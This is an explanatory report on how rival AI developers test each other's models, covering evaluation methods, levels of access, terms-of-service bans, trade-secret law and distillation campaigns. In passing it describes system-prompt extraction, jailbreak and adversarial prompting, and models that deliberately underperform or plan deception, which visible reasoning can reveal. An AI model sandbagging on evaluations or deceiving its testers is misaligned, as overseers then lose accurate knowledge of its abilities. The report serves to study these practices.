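# Safety testing between rival AI developers and its possible use as cover for anticompetitive conduct

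## How AI developers test each other's models and what they can learn

In safety testing between rival AI developers, one company tests a competitor's model for dangerous, deceptive or unauthorised behaviour. This is called a cross-developer evaluation, and it can happen with or without the competitor's agreement. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, agreed to one in the summer of 2025. According to OpenAI (2025), each company ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. Anyone with a paid account can also test a public model without asking its developer.

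A company that tests a rival's model for dangers also learns how good the model is and where it fails. It collects the model's answers, which it could use to train its own model. When two companies arrange a test together, their staff have a reason to meet and exchange confidential information. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, forbids some of the agreements the companies could reach at such meetings.

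In July 2026 Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, suggested that leading developers give one another a week or two of early access to new models, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*. Two months later The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed a plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to do further testing of each other's models. A Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, describes the draft agreement as legally binding. It says the draft gave each company access to the other's commercial models through the API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model and receives its answers. The draft excluded unreleased models, and each company promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to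 Test Each Other's AI*, a column for investors, that the companies dropped the deal at the contract stage for reasons that remain unknown.

### What a safety evaluation consists of

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether a model can or will do harmful, deceptive or unauthorised things. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares twelve developers' published policies and lists the dangers they mention most often: help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. Some policies also cover models that copy themselves across servers or hide their aims from their developers. Nine of the twelve developers set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A model reaches one of OpenAI's thresholds if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in making a known biological or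 chemical threat than the tools available in 2021 did.

To measure such a danger, the tester writes prompts, which are questions, tasks, or staged situations that give the model a chance to misbehave. The tester runs each prompt several times because a language model's output is partly random, so the model may refuse once and comply the next time. A grader then marks every answer. The grader can be a human expert, a program that checks whether code works, or a second AI model with written marking instructions. The tester then turns the marks into a score.

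The last step gives the tester more discretion than it seems to. Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts ten times each, and the grader marks 60 of the 2,000 answers as harmful, with those 60 coming from 40 different prompts. The tester could truthfully report either that 3% of the answers were harmful or that 20% of the prompts drew a harmful answer. Results also depend on the tester's effort, since a tester who gives up at the first refusal will underestimate what the model can do. This is why seven of the twelve policies that METR compared include a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities.

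Several of these scores would interest a product manager as much as a safety team. A test of whether a model can break into a computer network also measures how well it programs, and a test of automated AI research measures how well a model can do that research, which any developer would like to know about its competitors' models.

### Why a rival's tests are worth having

Developers already test their own models, and independent organisations test many of them. The main argument for adding competitors is that they may find problems a developer misses in its own models. At a conference in September 2026, Musk compared the present arrangement to "grading your own homework", according to International Business Times' *AI's Biggest Companies Are Calling For A Slowdown* (2026). 李, in *马斯克提出AI安全新思路*, adds that writers stop seeing the mistakes in their own manuscripts, and that a developer that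 keeps tuning a model against the same tests may end up with a model that passes them without being safer. Another company's tests, which the developer has never tuned against, would expose that. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that the 2025 exercise had much the same aim of understanding problems that each company's own tests may have missed.

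Rivals also have the skill and computing power to test each other's models. Their staff build similar models and know how they fail. Musk doubts that government officials have the technical depth to do this testing. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, adds that developers who pool computing power can test more intensively, and that safety work is then less likely to lose resources to other work when they are short.

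A competitor is still not a neutral judge. It has the expertise to test a rival's models because it sells a competing product, so it also has a commercial use for whatever it finds.

### What each level of access reveals

How much a tester finds depends on what the developer lets it see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. With black-box access, the tester can only send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access also lets it see some of the model's internal workings, and white-box access lets it see all of them. The paper is about independent evaluators, but a tester with a rival product can also use the same access for purposes other than testing.

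The public chat window gives testers the most limited kind of black-box access, since they see only what an ordinary user would see, with filters in place. If the model refuses a request, testers cannot tell whether it lacks a dangerous skill or is declining to use it. Message limits can also keep the sample too small for a firm conclusion. A rival testing this way gets only the commercial information that any customer could get.

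Through the API, a tester can send thousands of prompts automatically and measure how often a model misbehaves. The rival developer running the tests also learns the product's strengths and weaknesses systematically. It collects a large number of answers that it could use for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains similar abilities.

A developer can switch off safeguards by disabling the filters that screen prompts and answers, or by supplying a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that teaches a model to refuse. Either gives the tester a better idea of the worst the model could do if someone got around its protections. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades developers on safety, recorded that OpenAI had offered outside evaluators both kinds of access around the release of GPT-5, while Google DeepMind had only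 disabled filters. In the 2025 exchange, OpenAI and Anthropic temporarily eased external safeguards, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* A rival with this access can see abilities that are not available to customers. It can also work out what the filters catch and miss by running the same prompts with them on and off.

Visible reasoning means access to the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that these steps can reveal risks that the final answer doesn't show. They help a tester tell real inability from deliberate underperformance, and they may contain an explicit plan to deceive. A student model also learns more from these worked solutions than from answers alone, so a developer has good commercial reasons to hide them.

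Testing an unreleased model can produce a warning before the public is exposed to it, but the rival also learns that the model exists, how strong it is and roughly when it will launch. Lawyers call such facts competitively sensitive information, meaning non-public facts, such as release dates, costs or unreleased capabilities, that would help rivals predict or match each other's conduct. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body through which developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about threats. As of July 2026, its members did not show one another unreleased models, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports. Felstead suspects that fear of regulators may also explain why the 2025 exercise covered only released models.

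The time testers need makes this trade-off harder. Charnock and colleagues find that testers with one to three weeks can often identify only obvious vulnerabilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Musk's week or two would therefore allow a fairly shallow test, while 20 business days would allow a better one but give a competitor about four weeks' notice of a launch.

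Grey-box and white-box access can reveal a model's design. Some interfaces return log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. These let a tester estimate the rate of bad behaviour more precisely than by counting answers, but a skilled tester can also use them to infer the model's size and architecture. A tester with full access to the internal calculations may be able to recover parts of the model. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access inside the company, with offices, badges and company laptops. A competitor's staff seem unlikely to get the same. Charnock and colleagues worry that even independent evaluators who work for several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

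### Four ways a test can serve as cover

The mildest use is to gather competitive intelligence, which is information about a rival's products or plans that a company uses to make business decisions. A company could fill a "safety" test with questions about features it is thinking of building, then pass the results to its product team. With a public model, the safety label hides very little, since the company could run the same questions openly as a customer. The label matters when it gives the company access that customers don't have, such as to a helpful-only model or an early version. Companies also have other ways to learn about rivals' plans. Executives at both OpenAI and Anthropic pressed the banks advising on their share offerings for insight into the other's plans, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

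A tester could also use a model's outputs to train its own model, a practice called distillation. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information to detect it, with Chinese competitors in mind. According to 李, Musk argues that logs would show if a tester distilled a model or took intellectual property, but this works only if somebody keeps the logs. Google DeepMind and xAI told the Future of Life Institute that they neither log nor retain what outside evaluators send and receive, and the European code bars its signatories from storing or analysing test traffic without the evaluator's permission. Such rules protect an evaluator's tests, because a developer that studies them can train its model to pass, but they would also remove the evidence needed to show that an evaluator had misused its access.

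Testing can also harm a rival's reputation or its place in the market. A tester that chooses the prompts, the grader and the scoring method can also choose an unflattering headline for the results. Excluding rivals from the market takes longer and requires several companies. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers who certify each other could raise the cost of entry for everyone else without making models much safer. This is a columnist's prediction, but the conditions for it may be developing. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* describes a plan by those three companies to launch a safety standards body without government oversight by early 2027. A standard that only the largest companies can afford to meet would shut out smaller ones, even if its founders didn't intend it to.

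The most serious anticompetitive use of joint testing is as an occasion to coordinate. Engineers planning a test need to discuss which model, which version and which dates, and they could easily go on to agree that neither company will launch before the other is ready. The leading developers are already in regular contact. OpenAI has said that it is working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow the improvement of their products. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint rests almost entirely on public statements, does not concern model tests and does not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake. The plaintiffs'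 theory is that sincere people can still make an illegal agreement, and this theory would apply to a joint test as easily as to a joint slowdown.

The company being tested can also make accusations. For example, a developer using an ordinary paid account might find that a competitor's model gives dangerous help with pathogens, and report it. The competitor might then close the account and call the test espionage. It may believe this, since thousands of odd, repetitive prompts look much the same in a log whether a rival wants to measure danger or collect training data. It also has a motive to make the accusation. Musk has argued that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a rival's warning, and Ehsan concludes that a company that stays out of testing avoids having such a warning on record. One sign of good faith would be an offer to let a neutral party run the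 same prompts.

### Competitive, contract-breaking and anticompetitive conduct

The law distinguishes between three kinds of conduct that people describe as using safety testing as "cover". Studying a rival's product in order to beat it is ordinary competition, and customers usually gain from it. Breaking a promise wrongs the company it was made to. Many developers' terms of service contain a competitor-use ban, which forbids customers from using a model to build or train a competing one, and a testing agreement may add limits on what the tester can keep. Harming competition itself is a wrong against the market, because customers pay more, wait longer or have fewer products to choose from. In the United States, the main rule for dealings between rivals is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which applies only where there is an agreement. Courts condemn a few kinds of agreement outright and weigh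 the good and bad effects of the rest.

| Use of the test | Ordinary competition | Breach of contract | Possible harm to competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive intelligence | Measuring a public model's weak points as a paying customer | Giving product staff confidential results that the agreement reserves for safety staff | Trading launch dates and unreleased capabilities, so that each company can plan around the other |
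| Harvesting outputs | Reading a rival's answers to decide what to improve | Training a competing model on them despite a ban | Leading developers agreeing to cut off a smaller rival, with distillation as the pretext |
| Reputation and exclusion | Publishing an accurate but unflattering comparison | Publishing without the review that the agreement requires | Leading developers agreeing on a standard designed to keep others out |
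| Coordination | Agreeing on how to grade an answer | Passing a partner's secrets to a third company | Agreeing to delay releases or raise prices |

A breach of contract and harm to competition can occur separately. A company that secretly distils a rival's model may break its contract but still give customers a second, cheaper product, at least in the short run. Two companies can also harm competition while keeping every term of a testing agreement, if one of those terms requires both to hold back their next model. The rival's consent therefore resolves much of the contract question but very little of the antitrust question.

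## Whether the test is permitted: contracts, consent and trade secrets

A developer that wants to test a rival's public model without asking normally opens an account and so accepts the rival's terms of service. The terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all ban using their services to build competing models. Most do not specify whether a safety test counts as building a competing model, and OpenAI and Anthropic had a dispute over such a case in the summer of 2025.

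### The dispute over access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, WIRED reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was systematically comparing Claude with OpenAI's own models. The tests covered coding, creative writing and safety, and the safety tests used prompts about child sexual abuse material, self-harm and defamation. WIRED said OpenAI used the results to see how its own models behaved under similar conditions and to adjust them where needed.

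Anthropic's spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said that OpenAI's technical staff had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in the run-up to the launch of GPT-5, and called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) identifies the relevant clause as the competitor-use ban. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's chief communications officer, replied that it was "industry standard to evaluate other AI systems to benchmark progress and improve safety". Wong also pointed out that OpenAI had not restricted Anthropic's access to its own API.

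These statements are compatible. Engineers who use Claude to help write a rival product may well be breaking the ban, while colleagues who compare Claude's answers with their own model's may not be. Anthropic seemed to accept this distinction when it promised to keep API access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations" and called such access standard industry practice.

However, The Decoder notes that Anthropic never clarified whether OpenAI would still qualify for that access. Anthropic also left unclear which of OpenAI's uses had broken the terms, and how it would distinguish benchmarking for safety from benchmarking to improve GPT-5. At the end of August, TechCrunch reported that the OpenAI team that lost access was not the team that had worked on the two companies' joint safety exercise. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, told TechCrunch that the loss of access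 was unrelated to the exercise. If so, a company's safety researchers can have permission while its engineers are in breach, and shared accounts would make it hard to tell which group was using the model.

Developers have also withdrawn access for reasons unrelated to testing. In June 2025 Anthropic removed most of the coding tool Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". In January 2026 staff at xAI found that Claude no longer worked in Cursor, another coding tool. According to an internal memo quoted in VentureBeat's *Anthropic cracks down on unauthorized Claude usage by third party harnesses*, this was due to a new policy that Anthropic was enforcing against "all its major competitors". OpenAI later decided to withdraw its own models from Cursor after SpaceX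 bought the tool. In the view of the market research firm IDC (2026), that decision turns model access into "a competitive instrument". Competition law limits such refusals only in narrow circumstances, so a tester who relies on an ordinary commercial account could lose it halfway through a test.

### What the terms forbid

The main documents are Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* (May 2025 version) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (April 2025 version). The Grok models now come from SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), the successor to xAI. SpaceXSI's business customers accept both its *Terms of Service* (2026) and its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

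| Developer | Competitor-use ban | Other bans that a safety test might break |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Customers may not "access the Services to build a competing product or service" | Reverse engineering or duplicating the service |
| OpenAI | Customers may not use outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services" | Model extraction; bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations" |
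| Google | Customers may not use the service to "develop models that compete with the Services" | Reverse engineering, extracting or replicating any component |
| SpaceXSI | Customers may not develop "products or services that compete with SpaceXSI, whether directly or indirectly" | "Jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection" |

Anthropic's ban depends on the customer's purpose. A developer that tests Claude to warn the public about a danger is not building a product. A developer that runs the same test to decide what to fix in its own model before launch comes closer to breaking the ban, because the result improves a competing product. OpenAI's ban depends on what the customer does with the answers. Publishing a count of the harmful answers does not use them to develop a model, but adding them to a training set clearly does. Neither company's wording settles whether a developer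 may read the answers and then change its own model.

These differences matter when a tester wants to automate its grading. Suppose it collects 2,000 answers from each rival's model and wants to use them to train a small classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to flag harmful answers. OpenAI permits this as long as the tester does not distribute or sell the classifier. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* lists classifiers and content categorisation among the permitted uses, although it begins by prohibiting customers from training any AI model without written permission. SpaceXSI forbids customers to train any AI system on its outputs, even one that does not compete with Grok, unless their order form allows it. The tester could therefore train its classifier on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models but would need SpaceXSI's permission to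 include Grok's.

Safety tests raise a further problem that ordinary product comparisons don't, because the tester deliberately asks for things that acceptable-use rules prohibit. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as of November 2025. All five prohibited abuse of the platform, which often included breaching its guardrails, and Anthropic and OpenAI specifically prohibited developing weapons. A tester who asks for help with a pathogen to see whether the model refuses is not developing a weapon, but the prompt looks the same as one from somebody who is. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms are often both detailed and vague, so researchers have to guess what the company intended.

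SpaceXSI is more explicit. It bans adversarial prompting, which means writing prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and exempts only members of an official red team (people a company authorises to attack its system) and anyone with its written consent. A competitor that wanted to try Musk's idea of mutual testing would therefore need written consent from his company first.

The terms also change, so a test that was permitted when a company designed it may be a breach by the time the company runs it. An earlier 2025 version of xAI's *Terms of Service* banned customers from using the service to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with" it. OpenAI's undated *Business Terms* contain almost the same competitor-use ban as the company's 2025 agreement but no ban on bypassing safety mitigations.

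### What happens after a breach

The most likely penalty is loss of access. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking the competitor-use ban, and it accepts no liability for the consequences. It may also end the contract for any reason with 30 days' notice. SpaceXSI may slow down or block individual prompts and answers without warning if it reasonably believes a customer is breaking the rules. This could spoil a safety test, because the tester might record a block aimed at its account as the model's normal refusal.

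Developers have not always told customers why they were suspended. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Stanford CRFM, 2024) reported that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their use policies, and only two of the ten gave users any justification when they enforced them.

The financial risk varies more than the wording of the bans suggests. Anthropic's terms rule out claims for lost profits and cap most damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for breaches of the competitor-use ban. OpenAI has a similar cap but can claim lost profits when a customer breaks its restrictions, and the cap does not apply if the customer acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. SpaceXSI has no cap for breaches of its acceptable use policy, which contains the ban on adversarial prompting. A tester who spent a few hundred dollars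 on jailbreak attempts could therefore face a much larger claim from SpaceXSI than from Anthropic, although SpaceXSI would still have to prove its loss.

### Benchmarking and publication

Some software contracts regulate comparative testing directly. For decades, several database companies forbade customers to publish performance tests without permission. Lawyers call these terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose unflattering tests of Oracle's database in the 1980s annoyed the company.

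The large cloud providers have milder, reciprocal terms for benchmarking. As of 2025, Amazon Web Services' Service Terms let customers run and publish "benchmarks or comparative tests or evaluations" on two conditions. Customers must disclose everything needed to repeat the test, and they must let Amazon test their products and publish the results, even if the terms for those products forbid it. Google Cloud sets much the same conditions for publication, and customers also need its written consent for any test on behalf of another very large cloud provider. Microsoft asks customers who offer a competing service to waive their own restrictions on competitive use and benchmarking.

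These clauses can reach AI models because the cloud companies sell them. Google offers Gemini through both Google Cloud and its developer API, and the rules may depend on which one a tester uses. A developer that publishes a test of Gemini run through Google Cloud gives Google the right to publish tests of that developer's own products. This seems fair between rivals, and it discourages companies from publishing criticism they would not accept themselves. The duty to disclose everything needed to repeat the test is harmless for speed tests but suits safety tests less well, because the prompts that persuaded a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous probably shouldn't be published.

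The business terms of Anthropic and OpenAI have no benchmarking clause, so a customer may generally publish results unless another clause prevents it. One clause in OpenAI's agreement might, because it bars each party from using the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. Read literally, that would cover a test report that names OpenAI. But the clause is headed "No Publicity" and seems to target companies that advertise their relationship with OpenAI, so a court might read it more narrowly.

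SpaceXSI has a similar rule about names, but its more serious restriction is that it treats "performance information relating to the Services" as its own confidential information. A customer's prompts and the model's answers count as the customer's. Under that wording, a tester could publish the transcripts of a test but perhaps not the score. The tester could argue that the same clause defines confidential information as something one party discloses to the other, and that it measured the score itself. Settling the point in writing before the test would be safer.

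### Whether a court would enforce the bans

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley, in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), doubt that courts would enforce many of these terms. A software licence normally gets much of its force from copyright, because copying the program without the permission it grants is unlawful. Henderson and Lemley argue that copyright largely does not protect a model's outputs or its weights (the numbers that training produces), because no human wrote them, which leaves developers very little to license. The developers' own terms make enforcement harder still, because Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXSI all give customers ownership of the outputs but restrict how they use them.

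A developer could still sue for breach of contract, but American copyright law overrides, or preempts, some contract claims under state law. Preemption stops companies from using contracts to create a private version of copyright over material that Congress left free. A federal court in California relied partly on preemption in X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024) when it dismissed claims against a company that collected public posts from the social network X. Henderson and Lemley expect competitor-use bans to fare worse than bans on harmful uses, because competitor-use bans also restrict competition and discourage good-faith research. When they wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over such terms.

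Other courts have enforced contractual restrictions. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that limited what buyers could do with a database of telephone listings, even though copyright did not protect the listings. In Bowers v. Baystate (2003), another appeals court enforced a licence's ban on reverse engineering against a direct competitor.

The dispute between SAS Institute and World Programming comes closest to a test between rival developers. World Programming, a British company, bought copies of SAS's statistics software, accepted the licence on screen, studied how the software behaved and wrote a competing program. The licence forbade reverse engineering and commercial use. In 2012 the European Union's highest court held that a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing, studying and testing a program to work out the ideas behind it, and World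 Programming later won in England. In the United States, however, a federal appeals court in 2017 upheld a judgment of about $79 million against it for breaking the licence and for obtaining the software by pretending that it would comply.

The European ruling may not help someone who tests an AI model through an API, because it rests on a right that belongs to people who hold a copy of a program, and API customers never receive one. The American judgment applies more directly. A rival developer that opens a business account and clicks "I agree" cannot easily claim that it never saw the terms, and its lawyers will understand them better than most customers do. Its best argument under California law, which governs American customers' contracts with Anthropic and OpenAI, may be a statute that voids contracts restraining lawful business. But in Ixchel v. Biogen (2020), the California Supreme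 Court held that judges must assess a restraint between two businesses by its effect on competition, so the statute does not void these bans automatically.

Public rulings may take a long time to arrive, because Anthropic and OpenAI send most disputes to private arbitration. SpaceXSI's customers have to sue in Wichita County, Texas. Whether the terms are enforceable matters less to someone who only wants to run a test, because the model runs on the developer's computers and the developer can close an account without asking a court. It matters more after the test, when the tester already has the outputs and the developer wants to control what happens to them.

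### Trade secrets and access by deception

Trade secret law applies even to people who never accepted any terms. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A company breaks the law if it acquires such information by "improper means". The Act's examples of improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty of secrecy, but it expressly excludes reverse engineering, which is working out how a product was made by studying it. The European Union's Trade Secrets Directive likewise permits "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product that is on the market, unless the person doing it is under a valid duty not to.

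Most of what a tester learns from a public model can't support a trade secret claim, because a developer can hardly call an answer secret if it gives that answer to anyone who pays. The developer may have a claim if the tester gets the model to reveal something meant to be hidden, such as its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. American courts have not settled whether breaking a contractual ban on reverse engineering makes otherwise lawful study an improper means of acquiring a secret.

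Public access alone isn't a complete defence, because the volume of copying can also matter. In Compulife v. Newman (2020), a company used a bot to copy a huge number of insurance quotes from a public website. The appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. An AI tester has a better defence, since developers sell API access so that programs can send many requests.

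Deception makes the tester's position much weaker, because the Act lists misrepresentation as an improper means. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, which runs an AI service for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. It alleged that someone at Pathway used a medical professional's credentials to get in and then wrote prompts to extract the system prompt. A developer that signs up under an employee's private email address, or pays a contractor to hide who is asking, risks a similar claim. If the test reveals nothing secret, the trade secret claim should fail, but a false promise to follow the terms can be costly by itself, as it was for World Programming.

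The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, sets another limit. In Van Buren v. United States (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information do not exceed their authorised access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This makes it unlikely that an account holder commits a crime just by breaking a competitor-use ban. Returning after being shut out is riskier. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), an appeals court found that a company broke the Act when it kept collecting data from Facebook after Facebook had told it to stop and tried to block it. If a rival closes a tester's account, the tester should therefore not open another under a different name, even to finish an important test.

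Trade secret law restricts a tester much more when the rival developer consents to the test. If the developer shows the tester an unreleased model under a promise of confidentiality, the tester has a duty of secrecy. Passing what it learned to its own product staff could then be both a breach of contract and a misuse of trade secrets.

### The proposed safe harbour for researchers

Independent researchers face the same bans with far less money for lawyers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) argues that the fear of lawsuits and closed accounts discourages useful safety work. It asks developers to make two voluntary commitments. The legal commitment is a promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow accepted rules for reporting vulnerabilities. The technical commitment is to protect these researchers from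 losing their accounts, either by letting trusted third parties such as universities approve them or by offering a fair appeal after a suspension.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up with many of the same authors, moves from access to what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for flaw reports, disclosure programmes at each developer that legally protect people who report flaws, and a shared system for sending reports to every affected company. The shared system would be useful between competitors because a prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

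No US statute provides this protection. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the federal ban on bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. The Copyright Office had advised that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over access, not the ban. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has had a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the federal hacking law. The policy covers people who access a computer "solely" for such research, and it does not prevent private lawsuits.

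A competitor could probably show good faith in its conduct, as the legal commitment requires, by reporting dangerous flaws privately, avoiding harm to users and keeping its prompts within an agreed scope. It would have more trouble showing a good-faith purpose, because a company that also used the results to improve its own product could not honestly claim to be testing solely for safety. A university asked to approve accounts might also hesitate to vouch for a rival's staff. Because the commitments are voluntary, a developer could exclude competitors from them. If it included them, it would waive its objection to the testing but could still enforce its ban on using the outputs to train a competing model. Written permission is therefore a much firmer basis for a cross-developer evaluation than a safe harbour designed for independent researchers.

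### Questions to answer before the first prompt

A tester should be able to answer these questions in writing before it starts:

1. Which terms apply to this account? The chat window, the API and a cloud provider may each have their own. Anthropic, for instance, has separate consumer terms, which forbid using its services to develop competing products. The tester should keep a dated copy, because Anthropic can change its commercial terms with 30 days' notice.
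2. Do any of the prompts break a rule even if the purpose is acceptable? If the test involves jailbreaks, the tester needs permission that names the accounts, models, methods and dates.
3. Does the developer know who is testing? An account in the company's own name, used only by the people running the test, avoids any suggestion of deception and keeps the test apart from whatever the company's engineers are doing.
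4. Where will the answers go? Somebody should decide in advance who may read them and whether any will train a model, including a classifier that only grades answers.
5. Can the tester publish the results and name the developer? If it uses a cloud provider, it should also decide whether it accepts being tested in return.
6. What will the tester do if it loses access halfway through? It should plan to stop, ask for a reason and label any results as incomplete.
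7. Could the tester prove later what it did? It should write down the purpose and method beforehand and keep its own logs. SpaceXSI normally deletes prompts and answers within 30 days, and customers who choose its zero-retention service leave no record of them on its systems at all.

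## Telling a safety test from the copying of a rival's capabilities

A tester that has permission to send prompts can still use the answers to train its own model, which is called distillation. The rival will find this hard to detect, because a safety test and distillation begin the same way. Researchers presenting at AI Village, the AI security group at the DEF CON hacking conference, divide distillation into five steps: select, seed, steer, generate and train. A safety tester also selects a model, writes starting prompts, steers the model towards some behaviour and generates answers. Only distillation includes the training step, which happens on the tester's own computers, where the rival can't see it.

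### How answers become training data

In distillation, a student model learns from the answers of a teacher model. The simplest method adjusts the student's weights to make it more likely to give the teacher's answer to a given prompt. After enough examples, the student also does better on similar prompts it has never seen.

Distillation can't copy a whole model, according to Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board. In her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explained that a developer using distillation still needs a model, computing power and other data of its own, but can speed up or skip some stages of the work.

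A few thousand answers from one model can be useful for training another. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models.

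The teacher can also grade the student's answers. In reinforcement learning, the student produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. If the grader is a rival's model, the student picks up some of its judgement without ever seeing an answer the rival's model wrote. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* adds that a developer can learn more by asking the rival's model to explain its grades. In another method, the developer sends the same prompts to the rival's model and the student, and trains a third model, called a discriminator, to tell their answers apart. It then trains the student until the discriminator can no longer tell the difference.

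A safety test produces the data that most of these methods need. Its prompts and answers can serve as training examples, and the tester's grades show which answers to imitate. If the tester also runs the prompts on its own model for comparison, it has the paired answers that a discriminator needs. A student model can even learn what to refuse from the refusals. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each method it describes also has harmless uses, which makes copying hard to detect.

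### What American developers disclosed in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee on China, accusing the Chinese developer DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American developers (Taipei Times, 2026). In the memo, which The News quotes, OpenAI says that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reached its models through third-party routers, which hid where the requests came from, and that DeepSeek's employees wrote code to collect the outputs automatically.

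Google published its own findings the same day. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the campaign was trying to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. It attributed distillation to companies and researchers around the world and did not name any Chinese developer.

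The most detailed report is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against Alibaba in June, involving almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* is the source for the abilities that Alibaba allegedly sought. In the table, "agentic" work means carrying out a task in many steps, often with other software.

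| Accused developer | Model | Exchanges | Abilities sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not named | Gemini | Over 100,000 prompts | Reasoning in languages other than English |
| DeepSeek | Claude | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading answers; rewriting politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Claude | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Claude | Over 13 million | Agentic coding and use of tools |
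| Alibaba | Claude | Over 28.8 million | Software engineering and agentic reasoning |

Anthropic identified the companies mainly from internet addresses and metadata, the technical information attached to each request. Some of Moonshot's metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic relied on the pattern of the prompts to show that the purpose was copying. One typical prompt told Claude to act as an expert data analyst and give complete, transparent reasoning. Such a prompt is harmless by itself, but Anthropic says variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

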